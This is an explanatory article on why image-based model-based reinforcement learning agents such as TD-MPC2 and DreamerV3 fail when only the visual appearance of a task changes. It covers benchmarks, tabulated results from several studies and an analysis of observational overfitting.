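# Why model-based reinforcement learning fails when the images change

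## What is a world-model agent, and what is a visual shift?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called a reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. In model-free reinforcement learning, the agent learns how to behave directly from experience. In model-based reinforcement learning, it also learns to predict the results of its actions, and it uses those predictions to choose actions or to practise them. This is useful because trials on a real robot take time and wear out the machine, and an agent that can practise on its own predictions usually needs fewer of them.

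Many of these agents receive only camera images, and some control simulated bodies very well from them. They can lose this skill when only the images change. In *VIGOR*, Park, Myung and colleagues (2026) replaced the surroundings of the simulated bodies with video but kept the bodies, physics and task the same. The normalised score of TD-MPC2, one of the strongest agents of this kind, fell to about 0.05. To find which part of an agent is responsible, we first need to describe its parts and define "only the images changed" strictly enough to measure.

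### From image to action

The walker is a flat, two-legged figure in the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated control tasks that Tassa, Doron and colleagues described in *DeepMind Control Suite* (2018). It earns more reward for keeping its torso upright and, in the walking task, for moving forward faster. The reward at each step is between 0 and 1 and an episode lasts 1,000 steps, so the return, or total reward for an episode, ranges from 0 to 1,000.

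Suppose the agent receives a 64 × 64 colour image of the walker, made up of 12,288 numbers that mostly describe floor and sky. The encoder, a neural network, compresses them into a latent state, which in the standard version of TD-MPC2 is a vector of 512 numbers. A dynamics model takes this latent state and an action (six numbers for the walker) and predicts the next latent state. The agent produces a rollout by repeatedly feeding the latest prediction back into the dynamics model with another action. A reward model predicts the reward at each step, and a value function estimates the reward that will follow after the rollout ends. The encoder, dynamics model and reward model together make up the world model.

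To choose an action, the agent uses either a policy network trained beforehand, which outputs an action directly, or a planner, which compares many candidate action sequences by simulating them with the world model.

Only the encoder takes the image as input. If a red floor makes the encoder map a familiar posture to an unfamiliar latent state, the dynamics model, the reward model and the value function all start from that state. Their only other information about where the legs are is whatever the agent retains from earlier images.

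### DreamerV3

A still image does not show how fast a leg is moving, so the agent needs some record of the recent past. DreamerV3, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues presented in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), keeps that record in a recurrent state $h_t$, a running memory that the agent updates at every step. The other half of its latent state, $z_t$, is a set of discrete codes for the current image $x_t$. One step of the world model goes like this:

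1. The memory moves forward, using the previous codes and the previous action $a_{t-1}$: $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$.
2. The encoder infers the codes from the memory and the new image: $z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)$. This distribution is the posterior.
3. The dynamics model predicts the same codes from the memory alone, without the image: $\hat{z}_t \sim p(\hat{z}_t \mid h_t)$. This is the prior.
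4. From $h_t$ and $z_t$, further networks predict the reward $r_t$ and a flag $c_t$ for whether the episode continues, and a decoder tries to redraw the image.

The training loss has three parts, with weights 1, 1 and 0.1:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} = -\ln p(x_t \mid h_t, z_t) - \ln p(r_t \mid h_t, z_t) - \ln p(c_t \mid h_t, z_t)$$

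$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} = \max\big(1, \mathrm{KL}[\mathrm{sg}(q)\,\|\,p]\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}} = \max\big(1, \mathrm{KL}[q\,\|\,\mathrm{sg}(p)]\big)$$

The prediction loss penalises errors in predicting the image, the reward and the continuation flag. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero when the two agree. The stop-gradient operator, sg, holds its argument fixed during the update, so the two KL terms contain the same quantity but train different networks. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}}$ moves the prior towards what the encoder inferred, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}$ moves the encoder, a tenth as strongly, towards codes that the dynamics model can predict. Because of the floor of 1 nat (about 1.44 bits), both terms stop affecting training once the divergence falls below that value. Without the floor,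 the encoder could make its codes trivial to predict by removing the information from them.

Redrawing the image keeps the codes informative. According to *MuDreamer* (2024), the reconstruction loss makes all information about the observation pass through the model's hidden state. That includes the floor and the sky. The loss counts every pixel, and the walker covers only a small share of them.

Two more networks determine the agent's behaviour: an actor that picks actions and a critic that serves as the value function. The actor learns only from imagined experience, while the critic also trains to a lesser extent on real trajectories. The world model and the actor generate the imagined experience in rollouts with a horizon of 16 steps, starting from latent states of past episodes, and the critic estimates the reward beyond that horizon. The actor raises the probability of actions whose imagined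 return exceeded the critic's estimate. In the actual environment, the agent samples actions from the actor and does no planning.

At test time, a Dreamer agent's actor reads $h_t$ and $z_t$, so the encoder and the recurrent memory run at every step, and a wrong code at one step goes into the memory for the next. The decoder, the reward model and the critic have no role in choosing an action. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) calls the Dreamer family's policy purely reactive, with a world model that is typically used only during training. That description is right for the decoder, the reward model and the critic, but not quite right for the encoder and the memory.

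### TD-MPC2

Hansen, Su and Wang (2023) left the decoder out of *TD-MPC2*. They argue that predicting raw images far ahead is hard and does not necessarily lead to good control, so the model should learn to predict outcomes instead. For image tasks, they use a four-layer convolutional encoder on 64 × 64 inputs and a weak augmentation that randomly shifts the training images slightly. The agent gets a short stack of recent frames instead of a recurrent memory.

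Write $\mathrm{enc}$ for the encoder and $d$ for the dynamics model. Training takes a short segment of past experience, encodes its first image as $\hat{z}_0 = \mathrm{enc}(x_0)$, and rolls forward with the recorded actions, $\hat{z}_{t+1} = d(\hat{z}_t, a_t)$. The loss is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H} \lambda^t \Big( 20\,\|\hat{z}_{t+1} - \mathrm{sg}(\mathrm{enc}(x_{t+1}))\|^2 + 0.1\,\mathrm{CE}(\hat{r}_t, r_t) + 0.1\,\mathrm{CE}(\hat{q}_t, q_t) \Big)$$

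with $\lambda = 0.5$, so that each further step counts half as much as the one before.

The first term, a latent consistency loss, penalizes the difference between the predicted latent state and the encoder's output for the actual next image. An encoder that gave the same output for every image would satisfy this term perfectly but be useless. The other two terms, cross-entropies (CE) for the reward and the value, discourage this because an agent cannot predict either from a constant. The value target is $q_t = r_t + \gamma \bar{Q}(\hat{z}_{t+1}, p(\hat{z}_{t+1}))$, the reward just received plus the discounted value of what follows, where $\bar{Q}$ is a slowly updated copy of the value function and $p$ is a small policy network. The loss therefore doesn't require the encoder to either keep or discard details such as the colour of the sky.

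At test time TD-MPC2 plans afresh for every action. Its planner, a sampling method called model predictive path integral control, works as follows:

1. Encode the current image as $z_0$.
2. Draw 512 candidate sequences of three actions each, 24 of them from the policy network and the rest from a bell-shaped distribution.
3. Roll each one out and score it by $\sum_{k=0}^{2} \gamma^k R(z_k, a_k) + \gamma^3 Q(z_3, a_3)$, where $R$ is the reward model and $Q$ the value function.
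4. Move the distribution towards a weighted average of the 64 best, and repeat. After six rounds, execute the first action only.

Spieler and Behnke count 512 × 6 × 3 = 9,216 evaluations of the world model for each action. The rollouts all start from the same $z_0$, so any encoding error affects every candidate, and sampling more candidates does not average it away. The error may or may not grow along the rollout.

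In the scoring formula, the value term can be much larger than the predicted rewards. If each reward lies between 0 and 1 and the discount $\gamma$ is 0.99, the three predicted rewards add up to at most 2.97, while the value term can reach about 97. The planner chooses based on differences between candidates, which may depend less on the value term than these totals suggest, but a three-step planner with a bad value function still has little useful information for choosing among them.

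The encoder can be replaced in both agents. *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) replaced the encoders in DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 with a frozen pre-trained encoder followed by one trainable linear layer, and left the rest of each algorithm unchanged. Other latent planners don't use a task reward and instead score a rollout by how close it ends to a goal.

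### What counts as a visual shift

Zelezetsky, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Space Perturbations Improve Visual Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, give a definition that fits the purpose. They start from a partially observable Markov decision process, which is a decision problem where the agent receives observations and has no direct access to the true state. Then they consider a whole family of such problems,

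$$\mathcal{M}(\Omega) = (\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{O}, P, R, \Omega),$$

with states $\mathcal{S}$, actions $\mathcal{A}$, possible observations $\mathcal{O}$, transition probabilities $P$ and rewards $R$. The observation function $\Omega$ maps each true state to an image, or to a distribution over images. All members of the family share the states, actions, transitions and rewards, and differ in $\Omega$ alone. A visual shift is a move from $\Omega_{\text{train}}$ to some other $\Omega_{\text{eval}}$. The walker's joints are at the same angles, the same torque moves them the same way and earns the same reward, and the picture is different.

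If $J_\Omega(\pi)$ is the expected return of a policy $\pi$ under the observation function $\Omega$, the visual generalisation gap is

$$\Delta_{\text{vis}}(\pi) = |J_{\Omega_{\text{train}}}(\pi) - J_{\Omega_{\text{eval}}}(\pi)|.$$

Take an invented example. An agent averages 900 on clean images of the walker and 600 after someone recolours the floor, so its gap is 300. A second agent averages 400 on clean images and 390 on the recoloured floor. Its gap is only 10, and it is still the worse walker on that floor. A gap is therefore hard to interpret without the two returns behind it. (Strictly, the definition discounts later rewards, whereas the Control Suite's scores are plain sums, so published differences in score are a close relative of $\Delta_{\text{vis}}$.)

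Zelezetsky and colleagues also assume that the best action in each true state does not depend on $\Omega$. This holds because the physics and rewards have not changed, but an agent may still be unable to find that action from the new images. Turning off every light in the scene, for example, changes only $\Omega$, yet no agent could close the resulting performance gap. Moving a camera can cause a milder version of this problem if the robot's arm now hides the object it should grasp. Their definition excludes most such cases by restricting the change to factors irrelevant to the task, such as texture, background and lighting. When the camera has changed, it is worth checking whether the images still contain the necessary information before blaming the encoder.

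### The benchmarks

Measuring the gap requires a task whose images can be changed without changing its physics. Simulators allow this because the code that renders the scene is separate from the code that simulates its physics. The Control Suite, for example, defines the observation function separately from the dynamics and reward, and provides images through an optional wrapper.

Robosuite is a benchmark for robot arms, roughly equivalent to the Control Suite for simple bodies. Zhu, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *robosuite*, built it on the same physics engine, MuJoCo, with nine standard tasks such as lifting a cube or fitting nuts onto pegs. Its returns are not comparable with the Control Suite's. Park and colleagues, for instance, run Robosuite episodes for 500 steps instead of 1,000.

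*RL-ViGen* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2023) adds controlled visual changes to existing simulators of locomotion, table-top manipulation, driving, indoor navigation and dexterous hands. Every agent trains in one fixed scene and is then tested in altered ones.

In Push-T, a robot pushes a T-shaped block across a plane into a target pose, using a single point of contact. *Revisiting the "Push-T" Robot Manipulation Task with Agentic Robotics* (2026) traces the task to a 2021 paper on imitation learning. Planning is awkward because the robot cannot pull the block, so it must go around it and push from different sides. *FlowOpt Policy* (2026) points out that a planner that averages two good plans may produce one that only rotates the block in place. Success criteria vary; the version in *Responsive Noise-Relaying Diffusion Policy* (2025) requires the block to cover 90% of the target area.

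### Colours, cameras and distractors

An appearance shift changes colour, texture, lighting or background but leaves every object at the same place in the image. A viewpoint shift moves or rotates the camera, so the same posture appears at different pixels. A distractor is something visible but irrelevant to the task, such as a video playing behind the walker. Distractors overlap with appearance shifts, but a moving distractor adds a difficulty because a world model may try to predict its dynamics.

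Park and colleagues test seven shifts on the Control Suite, each at two levels of difficulty:

| Shift | Kind | From easy to hard |
|---|---|---|
| Object colour | appearance | random body colour, with a separate colour range for each level |
| Background colour | appearance | random colour for ground or sky, again with separate ranges |
| Background video | appearance, moving distractor | video in the sky only; then everywhere except on the agent |
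| Light colour | appearance | random colour, with separate ranges |
| Light position | appearance | average horizontal angle of 30°; then 60° |
| Moving light | appearance | light circles the agent once in 400 steps; then once in 200 |
| Camera position | viewpoint | random offset of up to 0.08 along each axis; then up to 0.15 |

Six of the seven are appearance shifts, and the seventh moves the camera only slightly. An average over all seven therefore measures little about how well a method handles changes in viewpoint. Park and colleagues test camera rotations separately and call them an open problem for their method.

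Some tests of "visual generalisation" are not visual shifts in the sense defined above. RL-ViGen, by Yuan and colleagues, has five categories of test, and the first three (appearance, camera and lighting) are visual shifts. The fourth changes the layout of the scene, for example by training a car on highways and testing it in tunnels and roundabouts. The fifth changes the body, so that an agent trained on one model of robot arm must control another. These last two can change what an action does, so a failure may have nothing to do with the encoder. The Control Suite tasks in *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* are a subtler case. They vary the background colours and also the sizes of the simulated bodies, by up to 30%, which can change how a leg swings as well as how it looks.

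### What the agent has met before the test

Two studies can use the same task and the same shift but test different abilities, depending on when the agent first sees altered images.

In zero-shot testing, the agent trains on clean images, and its weights then stay fixed while it is scored on a kind of image it has not trained on. RL-ViGen uses this procedure. Zero-shot testing is the hardest of the three settings because the agent gets no data on what will change.

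Other researchers train with distractors present. Videos play behind the walker from the first episode, and the agent has to learn from rewards and its own actions which parts of the image matter. Success here shows that an agent can learn to ignore distractors that were present during training, but not that an agent trained on a plain background would cope when it first encounters them.

The third possibility is test-time adaptation, where the agent trains on clean images and then keeps learning from the images it finds in the changed environment. Park and colleagues mention PAD, a model-free method that updates the encoder during deployment through a self-supervised task, one whose training signal comes from the data themselves. Such adaptation takes time in the new environment, and the agent may perform badly in the meantime. According to Park and colleagues, earlier methods for making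 world models insensitive to distractors typically relied on either adaptation or distractors during training, so the results of those methods do not show whether a world-model agent can handle a visual shift zero-shot.

The boundary between the first two settings is not always clear. Park and colleagues collect all their experience in the clean environment and describe their tests as zero-shot, but during training they blend photographs of unrelated places into half of each batch of images. Their agent has therefore trained on cluttered images without ever acting in a cluttered environment. *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* is also a borderline case, because its Control Suite agents train on 80% of the available colours and sizes and are tested on the remaining 20%. These agents have not seen the test colours, but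 they have already learned from varied ones. An agent that has learned to ignore a hundred backgrounds can ignore a new one more easily than an agent that has seen only one.

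## How much performance is lost when only the image changes?

Agents lose anywhere from almost none to almost all of their performance, depending on the agent and on what changes in the image. Park and colleagues made the broadest measurements, comparing their own method with eight existing agents in zero-shot tests.

### Eight agents on two benchmarks

The test has six Control Suite tasks: walking and standing with the walker, running with a two-legged cheetah, spinning an object with a finger, reaching a target with a jointed arm, and swinging up a pole on a cart. It also has four Robosuite tasks, in which a robot arm opens a door, lifts a cube, puts a nut on a peg or inserts a peg into a hole. Each result is an average over ten random seeds, and each training run lasts a million gradient steps. The Control Suite has seven shifts at two levels each, for a total of fourteen conditions. The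 Robosuite scenes combine several changes at once and come in easy, hard and extreme versions.

Four of the eight agents have a world model: TD-MPC2, DreamerV3, HRSSM (a DreamerV3 variant that does not reconstruct pixels) and Dr. G (a relative of an older Dreamer, designed for unfamiliar images). The other four are model-free. DrQ-v2 uses only weak augmentation, as TD-MPC2 does, while SVEA, SRM and SimGRL use strong augmentation. For example, SRM deletes bands of spatial frequencies from the image, and SimGRL blends unrelated pictures into it.

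Park and colleagues plot the returns on clean images but tabulate only the returns on shifted images. They do report how many episodes each agent needs on clean images to reach 75% of TD-MPC2's final clean return. They count a run that never reaches this level as 1,000 episodes on the Control Suite and 2,000 on Robosuite, so an average near these limits suggests that many runs failed.

| Agent | World model | Control Suite: episodes to 75% (clean) | Control Suite: mean return under shift | Robosuite: episodes to 75% (clean) | Robosuite: mean return under shift |
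|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | yes | reference | 599 | reference | 40 |
| DreamerV3 | yes | 553 | 635 | 1,845 | 64 |
| HRSSM | yes | 847 | 663 | 2,000 | 45 |
| Dr. G | yes | 617 | 624 | 1,965 | 54 |
| DrQ-v2 | no | 895 | 626 | 1,365 | 41 |
| SVEA | no | 640 | 726 | 1,780 | 83 |
| SRM | no | 722 | 752 | 1,370 | 92 |
| SimGRL | no | 657 | 710 | 1,990 | 40 |

TD-MPC2 performs best on clean images but has the lowest mean score under shift on both benchmarks, though on Robosuite by only a tenth of a point. Early in training, after 100,000 gradient steps on the Control Suite, its normalised score on clean images is about 0.80, compared with 0.61 for DreamerV3, 0.56 for SVEA and 0.25 for HRSSM. Under shift, the same TD-MPC2 agents rank in the middle.

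The clean column is needed to interpret the shifted scores, as HRSSM's Robosuite results show. HRSSM's average time to reach even a quarter of TD-MPC2's clean return is at the cap, so it never learned those tasks well. Its shifted mean is still higher, at 45 versus 40 for TD-MPC2. That isn't evidence that HRSSM is more robust, because it had much less clean performance to lose.

The mean scores on Robosuite also understate how far performance collapses. TD-MPC2 averages 1.0 on door opening, 1.8 on lifting and 0.7 on nut assembly. Nearly all of its score comes from the peg-in-hole task, where it gets 157. All eight agents get at least 129 on that task, including those that fail at almost everything else, so even a poor policy may collect much of that reward. The interquartile mean, which averages only the middle half of the results, is 1.7 for TD-MPC2 across Robosuite, compared with 30 for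 DreamerV3 and 51 for SRM.

On the Control Suite, by contrast, TD-MPC2's interquartile mean is higher than its ordinary mean (672 versus 599). TD-MPC2 still works in many of the fourteen conditions but fails badly in a few, which pull down the ordinary mean.

### Which changes do the damage

TD-MPC2 scores lowest under the hard video background, with a normalised score of about 0.05. It scores about 0.32 under a hard change in either the background colour or the colour of the light. If these scores use the same scale as the 100,000-step results, where the clean score had already reached 0.80, TD-MPC2 loses more than half of its performance when the background colour changes and nearly all of it when the background is a video.

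DreamerV3 struggles with the same three shifts, and its performance also drops sharply under the larger change in camera position. HRSSM loses performance even under the easy version of that camera shift. Park and colleagues do not name object colour, light position or the moving light as causes of a sharp drop in either TD-MPC2 or DreamerV3.

One plausible reason is that the body covers a small part of the image, so recolouring it changes few pixels, whereas a new background or a coloured light changes most of them. But the number of changed pixels can't be the whole explanation, because SimGRL keeps a score of about 0.79 under the same hard video. It was trained with unrelated pictures blended into its observations, which is a fairly similar kind of disturbance. The loss therefore depends on the agent's training as well as on the shift.

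These differences make the overall mean a poor guide to any particular deployment. A total collapse in one of fourteen equally weighted conditions lowers the average by at most about a fourteenth. The 0.05 is more relevant to someone who plans to run TD-MPC2 in front of a busy street. If only a lamp is expected to move, there is less reason to worry than the mean of 599 suggests.

### Are model-based agents more fragile?

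Park and colleagues argue that visual shifts hurt model-based agents more than model-free ones because a shift first produces a wrong latent state, and the dynamics model then carries that error from one prediction to the next. A model-free agent doesn't make this chain of predictions. The group averages seem to support their argument. Under shift, the four model-free agents average 704 on the Control Suite and 64 on Robosuite, while the four model-based agents average 630 and 51.

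Differences in augmentation confound this comparison. Three of the four model-free agents trained on strongly altered images, while TD-MPC2 used only weak augmentation and DreamerV3 used none. DrQ-v2 and SRM show how much this can matter. Neither has a world model, and on Robosuite they reach 75% of TD-MPC2's clean return after almost the same number of episodes (1,365 and 1,370). When the images change, SRM scores 92 and DrQ-v2 scores 41. A dynamics model cannot explain that gap, which is much larger than the gap between the model-free and model-based agents.

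DrQ-v2, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 make no special provision for visual shifts, so comparing these three is fairer. DreamerV3 has the highest mean of the three on both benchmarks. Its lead over DrQ-v2 on the Control Suite is slight (635 against 626, with overlapping confidence intervals), and their interquartile means are practically equal at 738 and 740. The lead is small largely because DreamerV3 averages only 268 on finger spinning. Without that task, its mean would be 709 against DrQ-v2's 607. On the walking task it averages 796, more than any of the four model-free agents, including those that use strong augmentation.

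One of the two model-based agents beats DrQ-v2. The other, TD-MPC2, does worse than DrQ-v2 on five of the six Control Suite tasks and leads only on reaching, by 120 points.

Fragility depends on how much return an agent loses when the images change, as well as on its final score. DreamerV3 learns faster than DrQ-v2 on the clean Control Suite, so it may start from a higher return and lose more before reaching a similar score under shift. On Robosuite, DrQ-v2 may lose more, because it learns faster on clean images but scores lower under shift. Both comparisons rely on learning speed, which is a weak substitute for final clean return.

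TD-MPC2 is the clearer case, since it learns best on clean images but has the lowest mean performance after the shift. This fits the explanation that errors compound over rollouts, because TD-MPC2 uses rollouts to choose every action, while DreamerV3 doesn't use them at test time. But the two agents also differ in their training losses, in whether they have a decoder and in how they remember earlier frames, and these differences could also explain the result.

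Augmentation may, however, help less when the encoder must also serve a dynamics model. Dr. G has a world model and trains with strong augmentation, but it scores 624 on the Control Suite, no better than DrQ-v2 and about 100 points below SVEA. Dr. G builds on the first Dreamer, though, which is several generations old, so the comparison changes more than one thing. When Park and colleagues add augmentation and consistency losses to TD-MPC2, its mean rises to 778, above every model-free agent in their test.

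The results show that TD-MPC2 is fragile, but they don't show that having a world model makes an agent fragile. *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalizing Visual Reinforcement Learning* describes overfitting to the training images as a problem of visual reinforcement learning in general. DrQ-v2 has no world model and scores 41 on Robosuite, so an agent without one can also lose much of its performance. Comparing DrQ-v2 with DreamerV3 doesn't isolate the effect of the world model, because DrQ-v2 receives three stacked frames of 84 × 84 pixels and DreamerV3 receives a single frame of 64 × 64. A controlled test would train agents with and without a dynamics model, using the same encoder, image size and augmentation, and report returns on both the original and the changed images.

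### Recolouring Push-T

The agents discussed so far learned from rewards. *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) tests planners that instead score a rollout by how close its final latent state is to that of a goal image.

They compared three world models on Push-T. LeWM and PLDM each learn an encoder and a dynamics model together from recorded trajectories. DINO-WM uses DINOv2, a pre-trained encoder, keeps it frozen and learns only the dynamics. All three trained on the same expert recordings. With starts and goals from expert behaviour, LeWM succeeded in 94% of attempts, DINO-WM in 92% and PLDM in 78%. (TD-MPC2 managed only 12% when it had to learn from these recordings without acting itself, so it plays no part in the robustness tests.)

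Each goal lay 25 steps ahead of the start in a recorded trajectory, and the agent had 50 steps to reach it. The planner refined 300 candidate sequences over 30 rounds, and the agent then carried out the whole 25-step plan before receiving a new image. Each episode therefore allowed only two plans, so an encoding error at the start could spoil half the episode.

Maes and colleagues then changed one property of the scene at a time. Many of their changes, such as the size of the block or the shape of the pusher, can alter the physics as well as the picture. The colour changes are pure visual shifts:

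| What changes colour | LeWM | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.8% | 50.8% | 20.0% |
| Target marker | 14% | 10% | 20% |
| Pusher | 12% | 8% | 18% |
| Block | 22% | 18% | 18% |
| Background | 6% | 6% | 10% |

The success rates in the top row are far below the 94%, 78% and 92% of the expert test because these starts and goals come from a policy that moves at random. For LeWM, this change alone lowers success by 43 percentage points, to 50.8%, which is the right baseline for measuring the effect of colour. Recolouring the background lowers success by another 45 points, eliminating nearly nine-tenths of the remaining successes. Comparing 6% with 94% would make the effect of colour look about twice as large as it is.

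The effect on LeWM and PLDM is large even when the changed object is small. The pusher covers little of the scene, but changing its colour cuts PLDM's success rate from 50.8% to 8%. Changing its shape leaves PLDM at 52%, even though shape, unlike colour, can affect how the pusher meets the block. The size of the changed area therefore doesn't explain the drop. The pusher's position matters more, because the planner can hardly do anything useful if its estimate of that position is wrong.

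DINO-WM's success rate stays between 18% and 20% for three of the four colour changes, but it starts at only 20%, so it has little room to fall. All the colour results are multiples of 2%, as they would be with 50 attempts each. If that is the sample size, the drop from 20% to 10% with a new background is a drop from ten successes to five, which could easily be chance. The test doesn't show whether the frozen encoder protects DINO-WM from colour changes or whether the model was failing for other reasons.

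The choice of colour also matters. Maes and colleagues tested LeWM with background colours from around the whole colour wheel. Success stayed high near the original white and towards green, the colour of the target marker in the standard scene, but collapsed towards red, blue and purple as these became more intense. They suggest that the model has come to depend on particular contrasts between background and foreground. An average over random colours therefore mixes backgrounds the agent can handle with backgrounds it cannot, and would change with the range of colours tested.

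Maes and colleagues also placed solid squares on the image as distractors. In every model they tested, a few squares had little effect, but success fell rapidly as they added more, in a curve they describe as quadratic. Some of this loss may be unavoidable. The squares go at random places and can cover the block or the pusher, so a crowded image may no longer contain what the planner needs. This makes them different from a video behind the walker, which leaves the walker in view.

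### Prediction error is a poor warning sign

Maes and colleagues tested whether a world model's prediction error can be used to detect when a shift causes planning to fail. Using LeWM and PLDM, they ran 256 trajectories in each of four settings: expert data from training, expert data held out from training, random behaviour, and random behaviour with every available scene property varied together. For each trajectory, they recorded the model's mean squared prediction error and whether the plan succeeded.

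The prediction error rose as the settings moved away from the training data. But within each setting, even under the strongest shift, successful and failed plans had largely overlapping errors, so the error did not reliably predict whether a plan would work. Maes and colleagues conclude that the main cause of failure is unfamiliar inputs, not the size of the prediction error.

The overlap alone does not establish that cause. The strongest setting changes sizes and shapes as well as colours, so it doesn't isolate visual shift. The error may measure the distance between the predicted latent state and the encoder's output for the next image, which these models are trained to reduce. If so, an encoder that misplaces the block in the same way in both images can produce a small error and a useless plan. An average over the whole latent state may also count details that don't affect which action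 is best. Whatever the reason, an operator can't rely on this error to tell whether a planner is working in a new scene.

### Grass, road, and changing both

Testing one image change at a time can also underestimate the damage. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) used Car Racing, a simple driving game in which the agent sees a grey road and green grass from above. Their world model learned from 600 recorded drives. A separate reward model learned from a person's choices between pairs of short clips, and a planner used both models to compare random action sequences.

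When Kazantzidis and colleagues changed the colour of only the grass, or only the road, the car still drove competitively. When they changed both, its performance dropped significantly. This was one of several informal tests reported without scores, so the size of the drop is unknown. According to them, the reward model had learned to associate grey with high reward and green with low reward, so it needed at least one of these colours to tell good plans from bad ones.

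If that is right, an agent can pass every test that changes one thing at a time and still fail in a real place where several things differ at once. The Control Suite tests of Park and colleagues change one thing at a time. Their Robosuite scenes combine changes, and most of the agents' scores fall to nearly zero there at the hard and extreme levels. The combination may be only part of the reason, because Robosuite's tasks also demand more precision. On Push-T, one new colour was enough to make LeWM and PLDM fail, so an agent does not always have a second cue to fall back on.

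## Why does success on training images not carry over?

Training adjusts an agent until its losses are low on the images it has collected. Many encoders reach equally low losses on those images but produce different outputs for other images. The agent's starting weights or architecture can affect which encoder it learns, and a good training score is no evidence that this encoder will work when, for example, the floor is red.

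### What the losses compare

In TD-MPC2, Hansen and colleagues compute every term of the world model's loss on a replay buffer, which stores the agent's past experience. The reward term compares a prediction with a recorded reward, which comes from outside the model. The value term is only partly based on outside data, because its target includes the agent's own estimate of future value. The consistency term has no outside reference, because the same encoder produces both the starting point and the target.

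The reconstruction loss ties DreamerV3 more closely to the image. But the model produces both sides of its own KL terms, and Hafner and colleagues also train it on replayed experience. If the background is the same in all the replayed images, the encoder's response to other backgrounds doesn't affect any term in either agent's loss. TD-MPC2's weak augmentation helps little, because shifting an image by a few pixels doesn't change its colours. According to Park and colleagues, both families of agent assume that training and test images come from the same distribution.

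### A toy encoder

Suppose the true state is a single number $s$, the agent's position on a line, and the only other thing in the image is the brightness of the background, $b$. In training $b$ is always 1. The encoder is

$$\mathrm{enc}(s, b) = s + 0.5b - 0.5.$$

On every training image, $b = 1$ and the encoder outputs exactly $s$, because the constant $-0.5$ cancels the $0.5b$ term. Training therefore does not penalise the weight of 0.5 on $b$. When $b = 3$, the encoder outputs $s + 1$, so it is off by 1 for every value of $s$. Every encoder of the form $s + w(b - 1)$ also outputs exactly $s$ on the training images, so the ideal one, with $w = 0$, fits them no better than one with $w = 50$.

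More training does not help either, even if the loss compares the encoder's output directly with the true state $s$. For an encoder of the form $s + wb + c$, the loss at $b = 1$ is $(w + c)^2$, which has the same slope with respect to $w$ and $c$. Gradient descent therefore changes both by the same amount at each step, and $w - c$ stays constant. If training starts at $w = 1$ and $c = 0$, it ends at $w = 0.5$ and $c = -0.5$, which is the faulty encoder above. If both start at zero, the encoder is correct from the beginning, but only by luck.

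A penalty on large weights would fix this example, because the smallest weights that satisfy $w + c = 0$ are both zero. It would not work in general, because if the rest of the agent needed the output $s + 1$, the smallest weights would be $w = c = 0.5$, and the encoder would depend on brightness again.

The consistency loss has a further weakness, which remains even if someone computes it on the new images. Let each action $a$ move the agent by that amount, and let the dynamics model be correct: $d(z, a) = z + a$. On the bright background, an agent at $s = 4$ gets the latent state 5. It moves by 1, and the model predicts 6. The true position is now 5, which the encoder also turns into 6. The consistency loss is zero, yet both latent states are wrong. (This relies on the displacement being the same before and after the move, and on a dynamics model that passes it along unchanged.)

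If the task is to stop at $s = 5$, this agent stops at 4. Its reward model predicts the full reward there, but the environment gives less. The reward loss would expose this error, but an agent with fixed weights no longer computes it.

### Observational overfitting

The idea that an agent can fit the wrong part of its observations predates TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3. Song, Jiang and colleagues named and formally described it in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Their opening example is the video game Sonic the Hedgehog, where the reward grows as the character moves right. They trained model-free agents on 47 levels and tested them on 11 others. Maps of which pixels most affected the policy highlighted the score display and timer in the corner of the screen, along with clouds and background textures. An agent that received only the score display could still reach the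 training target of 5,000 points.

Covering the display with a black rectangle during training raised the average test reward by roughly 10%, from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another. The standard deviation between runs was about 40. But most of the test reward was still missing, so the display was at most a small part of the problem.

The encoder can depend on the toy background's brightness without raising the training loss, because that brightness is constant in training. Depending on the timer display lowers the loss, because the timer advances as the character does. An agent can learn a harmful dependence in either case, but dependence on the timer is harder to avoid.

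To study this without the complications of a game, Song and colleagues built observations from two parts,

$$\phi_\theta(s) = h\big(f(s), g_\theta(s)\big),$$

where $f$ shows the state in the same way on every level, $g_\theta$ shows it in a way that changes with the level $\theta$, and $h$ combines the two. They applied this to linear control problems with quadratic costs, which are simple enough to analyse exactly. On a single level, a policy can take its information from $f$, from $g_\theta$ or from any mixture of them and choose identical actions. Only the policy that ignores $g_\theta$ works on all levels. For a one-step version of the problem they proved that gradient descent from random starting weights cannot remove the part that depends on $g_\theta$, just as it cannot remove the weight on $b$ in the toy encoder. In the full problem, the loss of performance on new levels grew roughly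 with the square root of the number of irrelevant inputs. An image has a great many of those.

The gap also depends on the choice of network. Adding layers to these linear policies reduced it, even though a stack of linear layers cannot represent anything that a single one cannot. Song and colleagues attribute this to implicit regularisation, meaning that the architecture steers gradient descent towards some of the solutions that fit the training data equally well and away from others. They also trained sixteen networks on 100 levels of CoinRun, a platform game. Thirteen reached the same training score of 10.0 but scored between 3.0 and 6.5 on new levels. New CoinRun levels also change the layout, so this is not a purely visual shift, but the result shows that a training score can be a poor measure of what a network has learned.

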